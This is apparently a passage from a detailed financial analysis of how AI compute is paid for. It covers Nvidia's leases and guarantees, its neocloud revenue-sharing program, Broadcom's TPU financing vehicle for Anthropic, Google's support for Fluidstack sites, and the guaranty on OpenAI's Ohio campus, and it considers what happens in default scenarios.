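Nvidia would still owe Hut 8 the full rent. Hoodline's *South Texas Snags $9.8 Billion AI Megadeal With Miami Operator* (2026) reports that Hut 8 describes the first lease as take-or-pay, and Particle News' *Hut 8 inks $9.8 billion 15-year AI data center lease in Texas* adds that the tenant cannot end the lease just because it no longer wants the space. Hut 8 and its lenders would therefore lose nothing as long as Nvidia paid.

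Nvidia would lose Lambda's rent and probably its investment in the company, along with any money Lambda still owed for chips. It would also have to pay about $527 million in rent for one building in the first year, plus taxes and upkeep.

As the leaseholder, Nvidia would be the obvious company to take over the space, but the chips inside would belong to Lambda or to a company set up to hold them, and lenders would probably have a claim on them. US bankruptcy law normally stops landlords and lenders from seizing property while a court considers the case, so a replacement operator would need an agreement with Nvidia for the building and with Lambda's creditors for the chips. Nvidia could make this easier by buying the chips.

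Anthropic could lose access to about 350 MW during these negotiations. It can end the contract if Lambda commits a serious breach and does not fix it, but ending it would not give Anthropic replacement chips. Anthropic could also lose any advance payments. None of the disclosed terms gives it a right to take over the chips or the building, although a private agreement might.

The risk of insolvency depends largely on how Lambda pays for the equipment. In August 2026 it was seeking up to $3 billion from investors. The estimated equipment cost is more than five times that amount, so Lambda would probably have to borrow most of the rest.

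### If Anthropic stops paying

Lambda would take the first loss. It could cut off Anthropic's access and sell the capacity to other customers, but it would still owe its lenders and, under a sublease, Nvidia. On the estimates above, rent, equipment and electricity take up about 62% of the price Anthropic pays. If market prices had fallen by more than 38%, revenue from new customers would not cover even those three costs.

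Such a fall is more likely if Anthropic defaults. Anthropic would probably stop paying only if demand for AI services had dropped sharply, and other labs would then need less capacity too. Lambda might fail soon afterward, and Nvidia would then have to pay the rent alone. Hut 8 would bear the loss only if Nvidia also stopped paying.

Nvidia has a long commitment even if Anthropic pays every bill. Its lease lasts 15 years, while Anthropic's contract lasts about six. If both start together, about $6.4 billion of the $9.8 billion rent on that building falls due after Anthropic's contract ends. Lambda or another operator would then have to find new customers, and probably buy new chips. Nvidia also owes $9.8 billion for the other building, which has no publicly known customer.

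### Nscale's site in West Virginia

Anthropic's contract with Nscale has fewer layers. Nscale is developing the Monarch Compute Campus itself and will own and run the computing equipment. Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $44.6 billion over six years for about 460 MW, or about $1,350 per kilowatt per month. The Lambda contract comes to about $1,380, so the extra layers at Beacon Point do not seem to have raised Anthropic's price by much.

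Nscale has to raise money for both the building and the chips. It expects the first building and its power infrastructure to cost $10 billion to $10.5 billion, on top of the $21 billion to $22 billion for computing equipment, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi*. It had spent about $1 billion on the building by the end of September. When it updated its prospectus on November 12, it had no binding commitments for the financing that the Anthropic contract requires.

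Anthropic can leave the deal if that financing is not in place by a set deadline, according to The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal*. The contract divides the capacity into four lots, and Anthropic may also cancel a lot that arrives too late, without owing anything more for it.

Nscale has nevertheless placed some equipment orders that it cannot cancel. Trading Center explains that the contract excuses certain delays caused by an industry-wide chip shortage, but only if Nscale placed binding orders within an agreed period. Nscale would have lost this protection if it had waited for the financing. But if the financing does not arrive and Anthropic leaves, Nscale will still owe money for the equipment.

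Nvidia is discussing a residual value guaranty for the Monarch building. Under the guaranty, Nvidia would cover part of the loss if the building brought in too little after a default. The News International reports that Nvidia would step in temporarily if Nscale missed its construction payments, and would help find a buyer and a new tenant. The companies had not signed anything when that report was published.

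On September 29, Anthropic used an option to start 60 days of negotiations over a second building at the site, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей*.

Hut 8 was in a stronger position because it borrowed against a lease with a highly rated tenant. It raised the $4.25 billion for its first building in June, almost three months before news of the Lambda contract appeared. Construction at Beacon Point can therefore continue if Anthropic leaves, whereas Nscale would lose the customer whose payments its lenders would rely on.

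## What does Nvidia promise when it backs a neocloud, and what does it get?

In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to its customers through April 2032. The order is initially worth $6.3 billion, or a little under $1 billion a year. It builds on an April 2023 deal between the two companies. Nvidia said it guarantees that AI computing capacity will be in place when needed, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

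A typical five-year customer contract that CoreWeave signed in late 2025 ends around 2030, when the chips will be old and perhaps hard to rent out again. Nvidia's promise lasts more than a year longer. The promise also lets CoreWeave build before it has found a customer for every chip. Nvidia, CoreWeave's supplier and shareholder, is thus also its buyer of last resort.

### The 2026 revenue-sharing program

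In July 2026, Nvidia started the AI Compute Partnership, a program for smaller neoclouds that is built on a similar promise. The first partners it named were Sharon AI of Australia, which plans to install up to 40,000 chips, and Firmus Technologies, which is building a campus in Indonesia for up to 170,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Slips After-Hours On Report Nvidia Hit Pause On Cloud Revenue-Share*.

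Smaller neoclouds struggle to borrow because lenders want to see a five-year contract with a hyperscaler or another investment-grade company. AI startups want shorter contracts, and companies that mainly run finished models refuse to sign for more than a year. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) estimate in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that even a top neocloud would pay around 10% interest without such a contract, about four percentage points more than with one. In their model, the neocloud's pretax profit margin falls from 14.8% to 5.4% as a result.

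Nvidia's program offers lenders a substitute for the missing contract. Nvidia and the neocloud first agree on an hourly floor price per chip for each year of a term that usually lasts six years. Nvidia promises to rent capacity at that price, on take-or-pay terms, if no one else will pay more. The neocloud shows that promise to a lender, which decides how much to lend as if Nvidia were the customer. The neocloud then uses the loan and its owners' money to buy Nvidia's chips, and looks for other customers. It keeps all the rent up to the floor and gives Nvidia a share of anything above it.

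Nvidia's commitment covers only part of a facility's capacity, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). A neocloud may also stop serving Nvidia and sell the capacity to someone who pays more, according to Nvidia's report for the quarter to July (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia has no matching right to leave when rents fall.

### How Nvidia and the neocloud divide the rent

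Nishball and colleagues give an example with Nvidia's GB300 chips. In the first year, the neocloud rents them out for $6.75 an hour, the floor is $3.68, and Nvidia takes 40% of any rent above the floor. The rent exceeds the floor by $3.07, so Nvidia receives $1.23 and the neocloud keeps the remaining $5.52. The table applies the same terms to lower rents.

| Market rent per chip-hour | Neocloud receives | Nvidia's position |
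|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $5.52 | Receives $1.23 |
| $5.00 | $4.47 | Receives $0.53 |
| $3.68 | $3.68 | Receives nothing |
| $3.00 | $3.68, from Nvidia | Pays $3.68 for capacity worth $3.00 |

The floor falls over time and averages $2.36 across the six years. At that average, Nvidia would pay about $124,000 for each chip it had to rent for the whole term, though it could use the chips or rent them to someone else. Nishball and colleagues chose a low floor for their example and expect most neoclouds to negotiate a higher one.

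The terms Nvidia actually proposed may have been less favorable to the neoclouds. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, *Nvidia pauses revenue-sharing deals with AI cloud companies*, puts Nvidia's share at 50% of the rent above a base rate. If that rate were also $3.68, Nvidia would receive about $1.54 an hour in the first year and the neocloud would keep about $5.21.

Kress told investors that "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again through the rent. The hardware matters far more than the rent. Nvidia would receive about $2.3 billion a year from the rent if Sharon AI and Firmus installed all 210,000 chips, the program covered every one, and each earned Nvidia $1.23 an hour all year. Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, or about $2.3 billion every two days.

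### Why the floor protects the lender more than the neocloud

Lenders look at the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash a project produces divided by the interest and principal it owes. For these loans, they want a ratio of at least 1.3 assuming Nvidia pays only the floor, particularly in the first few years. A project that would have $130 million a year left after running costs can therefore owe its lenders no more than $100 million a year, so its cash could fall 23% short before it missed a payment. According to Nishball and colleagues, this rule typically allows a loan of 70% to 80% of the equipment's value.

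The owners have much less protection than the lender. Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of equipment with $750 million of debt at 7%, and repays it in equal installments over six years. It owes about $157 million a year, so the floor must leave at least $205 million a year after running costs. The lender gets back all its money with interest. The owners receive the remaining $47 million a year, or $283 million in total on the $250 million they invested. If the chips are worthless at the end, the owners' return is less than 4% a year, and a floor that falls each year would leave them with less.

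Nishball and colleagues estimate that a neocloud would earn about zero, or slightly less, if it had to rent everything to Nvidia at the floor price. In their model, it earns 25.4% a year if it instead rents to other customers on one-year contracts. It would earn 40.7% on the same rents without Nvidia's program, but few neoclouds could borrow the money on those terms.

Nishball and colleagues modeled these returns for SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells due diligence, rental-price data and financial models to the lenders it encourages to make such loans. The logic of the loan does not depend on their forecasts, but the 25.4% figure assumes a particular path for rents over six years.

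### The pause in August

Nvidia paused some of the deals in August 2026, less than two months after announcing the program. The exact reason is unknown, but Mint reports that Nvidia had annoyed some neoclouds by seeking too much control. It told some of them to rent only to customers it had approved, and it preferred several smaller AI companies to one large customer. Some employees also worried about antitrust scrutiny. A spokeswoman said the program was "still in place" and continued to evolve.

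Nvidia had a reason to prefer small customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy its chips but also design their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic are developing chips too, but a startup that rents a few thousand GPUs will not. The analyst Daniel Newman calls the neoclouds Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" on customers that will not build competing chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*.

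The program therefore does little for frontier labs directly. Lambda's contract with Anthropic is the kind of single large rental that Nvidia wanted to avoid. If neoclouds in the program reserved their chips for smaller companies, the labs might find less capacity to rent.

### Nvidia's commitments in November

Nvidia reported four large commitments for October 25, 2026 that involve data centers or cloud capacity. They fall due under very different conditions.

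| Commitment | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | Up to $118 billion | If another company defaults |
| Agreements with neoclouds | $32 billion | If a neocloud delivers the capacity and no one else pays more for it |
| Data-center leases not yet begun | $74 billion | Once the landlord delivers the building, unless another company takes over the lease |
| Cloud service agreements | $28 billion | As cloud companies supply capacity for Nvidia's own research |

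Only $3.5 billion of the guarantees covers neoclouds' building leases. Another $9.5 billion supports power and computing systems, and up to $105 billion supports OpenAI's leases at a campus in Ohio, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). ABC Color reports that Nvidia has not yet paid anything under a guarantee. By July, the neoclouds had placed $712 million in escrow to cover part of any loss on their leases.

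The four amounts total $252 billion, which is not a useful measure of what Nvidia could lose because it combines the cost of research capacity that Nvidia expects to use with guarantees that cost nothing if tenants pay their rent. Some promises are also alternatives to each other, as when Nvidia backs both the lease and the computing capacity of the same neocloud. If the neocloud opens on time but finds no customers, Nvidia pays the floor, which the neocloud can use for rent. If the neocloud fails before it opens, Nvidia owes the landlord but does not have to rent any chips.

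In July, when the neocloud agreements stood at $36 billion, Nvidia expected to pay almost nothing on them before February 2027 and no more than $8 billion in any of the following four fiscal years. It could afford those payments, having generated $43.8 billion of free cash flow in the October quarter. Because Nvidia expected to pay so little before February 2027, payments cannot explain the fall from $36 billion to $32 billion. Neoclouds may have sold some of the capacity to others, or Nvidia may have canceled or changed some agreements.

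In July, Nvidia listed $20 billion of leases that it expected to reassign to other companies. They would last about fifteen years and start in fiscal 2028 and 2029. The amount, length and dates match its two leases at Beacon Point, so Nvidia probably intended to pass on both buildings. A company that takes over a lease usually owes the rent directly to the landlord, so Hut 8's lenders would care whether Nvidia remained liable if that company failed.

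The technology news site The Information reached a different total in October, counting more than $170 billion that Nvidia had at risk for neoclouds and other large customers (Dina, 2026, *Huang*). Up to $164.5 billion of this was guarantees and other commitments, and more than $7 billion was investments in neoclouds. Three amounts in Nvidia's July report add up to exactly $164.5 billion: $108.5 billion of guarantees, $36 billion of neocloud agreements and the $20 billion of leases for other companies.

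The Information's total of $164.5 billion leaves out the capacity and buildings that Nvidia wants for its own research, so it is a better measure of support for customers. But almost two-thirds of it is the Ohio guarantee for OpenAI, and the rest comes to $59.5 billion.

Nvidia can also lose money even if no default triggers its guarantees. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) notes that Nvidia had another $23 billion of commitments, mostly equity investments, scheduled through January 2028. Its customers also owed it $81 billion for past purchases.

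### The charge of circular financing

Critics say Nvidia creates part of the demand for its own chips. It invests in customers or helps them borrow, and they spend the money on Nvidia hardware. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, has also bet against Nvidia. He argues that these deals make it hard to tell how much chip demand comes from profitable use of AI and how much depends on new financing, according to BTC-ECHO's *Starinvestor Michael Burry warnt vor Nvidia*.

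The commentator Ed Zitron compares Nvidia with Cisco and Lucent, which lent telecom companies money to buy their equipment around 2000 and took losses when those customers failed. He thinks Nvidia's approach is smarter because the company has not become a bank, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Calls Nvidia’s $500B Wall Street Tie-Up A ‘Sign Of Desperation’*.

Nvidia replies that the demand is real and that its customers lack only credit. Kress said in August that frontier labs are growing faster than their balance sheets can support. She stressed that outside lenders judge every neocloud deal on its merits, and added, "We're not making loans." She also argued that if one customer fails, another can use the same chips.

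The claim about loans is true of the revenue-sharing program, but in the quarter to July Nvidia did extend credit by giving some investment-grade customers longer to pay for large orders. The amount customers owed Nvidia rose from $38 billion in January to $63 billion in July and then to the $81 billion that Perera reports. Part of that increase reflects higher sales.

Burry's clearest example of Nvidia's money returning as sales is Valor, a vehicle that bought $5.4 billion of Nvidia chips for xAI to use. Nvidia invested $1.9 billion in Valor, and the investment firm Apollo arranged $3.5 billion of debt, according to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Calls Elon Musk-Nvidia AI Deal 'Fugazi'*. Nvidia therefore funded about 35% of its own sale, and outside lenders funded the rest.

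Nvidia could still profit from that deal even if its investment became worthless. At a gross margin of about 75%, roughly its average in 2026, the chips cost it around $1.35 billion to supply. With the $1.9 billion investment, its total outlay is about $3.25 billion, against $5.4 billion of sales. The lenders would bear much of the loss if xAI stopped paying. Nvidia therefore has less reason than they do to worry about whether the project makes money.

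Cash investments like this cannot account for most of Nvidia's sales. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies and had revenue of $177.8 billion. Even if those companies had immediately spent all of that money on Nvidia chips, it would have made up only 24% of Nvidia's revenue. The true share is lower, because AI companies also pay for staff, electricity and other suppliers' chips.

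Guarantees are harder to assess because they can make a sale possible before Nvidia spends anything. Kress said the labs Nvidia expects to support with its balance sheet would account for about a quarter of its business next year. If revenue grows by 70%, as Nvidia forecast in August, that share would be about $180 billion. According to Kress, the rest of the computing equipment would go to investment-grade customers "or those that are backed by one." Nvidia has an investment-grade rating, so the backed customers may include neoclouds that can borrow only because Nvidia supports them. In that case, more than a quarter of its sales could depend on its support.

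There is also good evidence of outside demand. Customers who renewed multiyear rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and rents for its newer B300 chips have risen by more than 60% since the chips were introduced. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) attributes both figures to Kress, but Anthropic's accounts also suggest strong demand. Anthropic rented extra capacity at high prices in the third quarter, and its revenue still exceeded its computing bill. At rents like these, a neocloud can repay its lenders from customers' payments, and Nvidia collects its share instead of paying the floor.

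Some of Nvidia's sales do depend on its support, as critics say, but its chips are not idle for lack of users. The weakness in Nvidia's position is that its losses would come at the same time. It would have to pay the floor when rents were low, which is also when neoclouds would be more likely to default on their building leases, Nvidia's shares in AI companies would be worth less, and fewer customers would be ordering new chips. Nvidia could find other users for one failed customer's chips, but it would struggle to do so if many customers failed at once.

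Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, expects something like this. In August he predicted that within two years a neocloud would sell for less than neoclouds were then raising from investors, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia’s Blowout Q2*. Bond investors also took the risk more seriously. The yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default more than doubled between late May and August, but only to about 0.8% of the amount insured.

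### Support after Jensen Huang

Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and Kress became interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer. On her first earnings call in the new role, she promised to be "disciplined and selective" in supporting neoclouds. She gave priority to suppliers, to whom Nvidia had committed about $390 billion, mostly for memory and other components, up from $279 billion in July.

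Kress said that when Nvidia does help customers, land, power and building shells will be among its top priorities. A building with a grid connection remains useful after its first chips wear out, and Nvidia can fill it with newer ones. If Nvidia instead promises to rent particular chips, it is left with hardware that loses value every year.

Kress also described the conditions on Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds. The neocloud must raise its own financing, and the capacity must be running and pass Nvidia's checks before Nvidia owes anything. If a project is late, Nvidia can reduce or cancel its commitment. "Our guarantee doesn't exist anymore," Kress said of customers that miss their deadlines. Observer notes that she presented this as a clarification of existing terms, not a new policy.

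Under these conditions, the floor protects a lender if rents fall after the data center opens, but not if the neocloud runs out of money during construction or finishes too late. Protection against those risks has to come from the builder, the neocloud's owners or another guarantor.

Shares in Nebius and IREN rose more than 10% in overnight trading after the announcement. A month earlier, Nvidia's backing had not been enough for Firmus to raise money on the Australian stock exchange. Firmus had hoped to raise as much as $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, but dropped the plan in October after it struggled to win over global investors. Dina reports that Nvidia was at the time discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in the company.

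## How are chips and data centers financed for labs without a strong credit rating?

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on computing infrastructure in the United States, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent nearly that much for the project, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), with about $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for the buildings to house them.

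Few lenders would risk this much on Anthropic's credit alone, because its rating is just below investment grade. Instead, new companies borrow the money, and a supplier with stronger credit agrees to absorb part of the loss if the customer stops paying. Broadcom backs the debt on the chips, and Google backs the rent on the buildings. Nvidia has made a larger promise for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease.

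### Anthropic's TPUs and Broadcom

Broadcom launched AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), in June 2026 with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The SPV borrows from investors to buy racks of TPUs, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. It uses Anthropic's rent to pay interest and repay the debt. If the rent clears the whole debt in equal yearly payments at about 6% interest, Anthropic owes about $8.2 billion a year.

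The investors pay in stages as the racks arrive, so the debt grows roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. Epoch AI expects about 16 stages, with about $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) describes a schedule lasting several years.

The investors hold three classes of notes, or tranches. Banks bought $6 billion of A1 notes, which pay one percentage point more than US Treasury bonds, and investors in asset-backed debt bought $24 billion of A2 notes at 5.75%, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. The other $4.5 billion is in B notes, which pay 8.5%. If money runs short, A1 and A2 holders are paid in full before B holders receive anything. Broadcom supports only the A1 and A2 notes.

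If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Sale proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom then pays what they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The table assumes a default with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and leaves out interest and sale costs.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 investors lose | B investors lose |
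|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The debt may never reach $34.5 billion, because Anthropic will start paying for the early racks before the last ones arrive. The resale price is harder to predict. Fewer companies run their software on TPUs than on Nvidia's chips, so Broadcom might have few buyers besides Google.

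The Paypers describes Broadcom's promise as covering interest payments, while Epoch AI describes it as covering the debt itself. Epoch AI's version fits the reported $29 billion cap better. Five years of interest on $30 billion at 5.75% comes to about $8.6 billion, even if the SPV repays no principal during that time, so a promise to cover only interest would not need such a high cap.

### What Broadcom's support is worth

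The A2 and B notes depend on the same rent and racks, but the A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less interest, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Part of that difference exists because A2 investors are paid before B investors, so they would accept a lower rate even without Broadcom's support. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as an upper limit on what the support is worth to investors.

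The yearly saving shrinks as the SPV repays the notes. If it repays the A2 notes in equal installments over five years, the total saving is at most about $2 billion. Anthropic presumably receives most of this through lower rent. Broadcom's main reward for taking on up to $29 billion of risk is the sale of the equipment.

This estimate covers only the effect on the interest rate. Investors were willing to buy $4.5 billion of notes without Broadcom's support, but they might not have lent another $30 billion without it at any rate Anthropic could afford. In that case, the support made the purchase possible, which was worth far more to Anthropic than the saving on interest.

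Apollo (2026) presents the deal as the first of a series. The platform is meant to support more than 20 GW of computing capacity through 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. The first deal covers a little over 1 GW, so 20 GW on the same terms could require up to $690 billion of debt. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom already total $161.2 billion before interest, nearly five times the amount of the first deal. If investors financed all those leases the same way, Broadcom's caps would add up to about $135 billion.

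Other companies are trying to attract the same investors. In August, Nvidia and six large financial institutions launched financing platforms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). A month earlier, staff at the US securities regulator had concluded that some data-center debt falls outside a rule that makes a deal's sponsor keep part of the risk, so sponsors of such deals can pass all of it on to investors.

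### The five Fluidstack sites and Google

Fluidstack is leasing five sites to house the racks. A separate project company owns each site and has borrowed to build it. Epoch AI gives each site's capacity and debt.

| Site | Developer | IT capacity | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
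| Abernathy | TeraWulf and Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
| **Total** | | **1,428 MW** | **$15.2 billion** | **$10.6 million** |

A data-center shell usually costs $8 million to $14 million per megawatt, so lenders are probably paying for most of the construction.

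TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, or about $248 million a year in interest, to build the data centers at Lake Mariner in upstate New York. Fluidstack leases the buildings for ten years, with options to extend twice by five years, and starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf delivers it. The project companies use the rent to repay the lenders. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and related services, and pays for the TPUs separately through its lease with AI XPV Platform.

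Google's support roughly equals the debt and is much less than the rent. Fluidstack owes $6.7 billion over the first ten years at Lake Mariner, and Google supports $3.2 billion of it, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*. At Abernathy, Texas, Fluidstack has committed $9.5 billion over 25 years, and Google supports $1.3 billion, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack*. The lenders can therefore seek about what they are owed from Google, but TeraWulf's shareholders depend on Fluidstack, or a later tenant, for the rest of the rent.

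Google's support begins only when a lease does, so during construction lenders rely on TeraWulf's commitment to pay for finishing the buildings. They also have a claim on the warrants Google received for its support, but those would lose much of their value if the project failed. For backing the first two leases, Google got the right to buy 41 million TeraWulf shares at one cent each, or about $410,000 in total, according to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025). After Google increased its support to $3.2 billion, its warrants represented about 14% of TeraWulf.

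### If Fluidstack stops paying

TeraWulf's subsidiary Akela, the landlord for the first two buildings, must notify Google before it can end a lease over a default. Google then has 15 days to say that it will pay the missed rent, and must pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice. If the rent remains unpaid, or if Fluidstack becomes insolvent, Google has 30 days to check that the default is real. It must then do one of two things:

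- pay a termination fee, which goes toward the project's debt
- pay all the rent currently due and take over the lease

If Google took over the lease, the data center would keep running with Google as the tenant. If Google paid the fee instead, TeraWulf would have an empty building but much less debt, or none. Google would have up to 120 days to remove any of its equipment without paying rent.

Somerset Operating Company leases the land under these buildings, part of a 621-acre property, to a TeraWulf subsidiary, which subleases it to Akela, another TeraWulf subsidiary. Akela leases the buildings to Fluidstack. Fluidstack could therefore have lost its space if either subsidiary defaulted. The four companies signed an agreement that protects Fluidstack's lease in that case and lets Fluidstack fix the default itself.

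Lenders at Lake Mariner still charge more than lenders at Hut 8's Beacon Point, where Nvidia is reportedly the tenant and the rate is 6.129%. On $3.2 billion, the difference is about $52 million a year. Both groups of lenders face construction risk, so part of the difference probably reflects the conditions and limits on Google's support. The comparison is rough because the developers differ and borrowed at different times.

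Google's loss would depend on why Fluidstack failed. If Anthropic were still financially sound, Google could take over the leases, collect payments from Anthropic and perhaps lose very little. But Fluidstack might well fail because Anthropic had stopped paying. Broadcom would then have to find a use for racks in buildings whose rent Google had guaranteed. Google and Broadcom would have to cooperate, because the racks need a building with power and the buildings are worth more with working racks inside.

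Google might be able to use both, since it designs TPUs and runs a large cloud business. But it would also lose money on its stake in Anthropic and on Anthropic's cloud contract.

### OpenAI's Ohio campus and Nvidia

SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, plans to build and own the PORTS-Pike campus at a former uranium-enrichment site in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years. Nvidia has guaranteed part of the value of the first 4.25 GW of IT capacity and has an option to support most or all of the rest of the planned 8 GW.

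SB Energy must first raise the money and construct the buildings. It plans to deliver the first 4.25 GW in nine phases, starting in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. OpenAI starts paying rent on each phase as it becomes available, and SB Energy can use that rent to repay its lenders. The chips are a separate, larger expense.

Nvidia's promise is a residual value guaranty, much like the guaranteed resale value in a car lease. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* explains that SB Energy must first try to lease a site again at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell it. Nvidia covers only the remaining shortfall. For example, if the guaranty set a minimum value of $10 billion for a building and it sold for $6 billion, Nvidia would owe about $4 billion. Nvidia has published a form of the contract but redacted the exact formula.

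Nvidia's payments for all the buildings cannot exceed $105 billion, or about $25 billion per gigawatt. This is well above the usual $8 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt for a shell, at least partly because the guarantee also covers power and transmission costs. In July, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion for the whole campus. The final amount is lower mostly because it covers less of the site. At the rate per gigawatt implied by the July figure, the first 4.25 GW would have accounted for about $133 billion.

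### The steps before Nvidia pays

The published contract sets several conditions before Nvidia has to cover a loss in a building's value.

1. SB Energy completes the building and meets the readiness conditions in the lease.
2. OpenAI's subsidiary becomes insolvent, or it fails to pay and SB Energy intends to end the lease. Nvidia may make the missed payments itself to prevent this.
3. SB Energy notifies Nvidia, which has a set period to verify the default. The tenant's security deposit and a reserve for debt payments must cover costs before Nvidia does.
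4. Nvidia chooses what happens to the lease. It can take the lease over, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have it try to sell the property, let the lease end, or postpone the choice for up to a year while covering certain costs.
5. If there is still a loss, Nvidia pays it, up to the cap. SB Energy must also try to collect from the tenant's parent company, which guaranteed the lease, and from insurance. Any money it recovers reduces Nvidia's maximum payment.

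Nvidia's guaranty for each building lasts up to 20 years from the start of its lease. It ends earlier if OpenAI obtains a high enough credit rating, provides a guarantee from a highly rated bank, or ends the lease as its terms allow. Nvidia redacted the required ratings. If the lease lets OpenAI leave early, doing so would also end Nvidia's support, which could matter to SB Energy's lenders.

OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays out. The Next Web points out that this promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent, because Nvidia would be one of many creditors. It would be worth more if OpenAI defaulted on a lease but survived, or if it recovered after a reorganization.

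### What Nvidia gets from the Ohio campus

In return for the guaranty, the site must use Nvidia's AI systems for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of systems at the site would include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue.

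The $105 billion cap is therefore 53% to 70% of the revenue from one generation. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, one generation would earn Nvidia roughly $112 billion to $150 billion in gross profit. If customers bought and paid for a full generation before OpenAI failed, Nvidia could pay the whole guaranty and still make money on the site.

This calculation makes the deal look better for Nvidia than it is, for two reasons. First, OpenAI has existing and planned commitments for about 12 GW of Nvidia systems through 2030, including the first part of the Ohio campus. It might have installed many of the same chips elsewhere, in which case Nvidia would have earned the profit on them without the guaranty. Second, Nvidia might have to finance some of the chips, so it could lose money on the hardware as well as the buildings.

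But Nvidia is unlikely to owe the full $105 billion. The guarantees take effect phase by phase, and the amount for each phase should fall as OpenAI pays its rent. OpenAI would also need new chips several times over 20 years, and a single upgrade could bring Nvidia more revenue than the most it could owe under the guarantees.

### If OpenAI fails when demand is weak

Nvidia argues that another customer could take over the Ohio capacity. This is plausible if OpenAI fails because a competitor has taken its customers, since the competitor would need more capacity. It is much less plausible if spending on AI has fallen overall.

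| Nvidia's choice | If other customers want the space | If demand is weak everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the lease | Nvidia sublets the space for about what it pays | Nvidia pays rent on space it may not need |
| Find a new tenant | The new rent covers most or all of the old rent | The building stays empty or rents for much less |
| Sell the property | The price is close to the guaranteed value | Few buyers come forward, and they offer low prices |
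| Let the lease end | Nvidia probably owes little or nothing | Nvidia probably owes a large amount |
| Wait up to a year | SB Energy has time to find a good tenant | Nvidia covers costs and may face the same choice a year later |

The size of the campus would make it harder to fill. The guaranteed 4.25 GW is two and a half times the power that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, was using in September 2026. SB Energy could divide the space by phase, but each phase averages about 470 MW and would still need a very large tenant. Nvidia's exclusive right to supply the site could also deter Google, Amazon or any lab that uses its own chips. Nvidia might have to give up that right to reduce its loss.

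SB Energy's lenders would be better protected, because Nvidia would owe them the shortfall even if no one wanted the buildings. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* argues that lenders can judge the value of land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years, and that the difficult risk was the tenant, a risk Nvidia has now taken on. Futurum may be too confident about the buildings, because they would lose much of their value if the tenant left and no other company needed a 4 GW data center in southern Ohio.

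The lenders therefore depend on Nvidia's ability to pay during an AI slump. Nvidia held $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities in July, a little over half of the $105 billion maximum payment. At its rate in the six months to July, it would take about nine months to generate the full amount in free cash flow. It would probably generate less cash during a slump, and OpenAI's insolvency could trigger the guaranties on every completed building at once. Nvidia would probably still be able to pay, even if some of its other guarantees also fell due.

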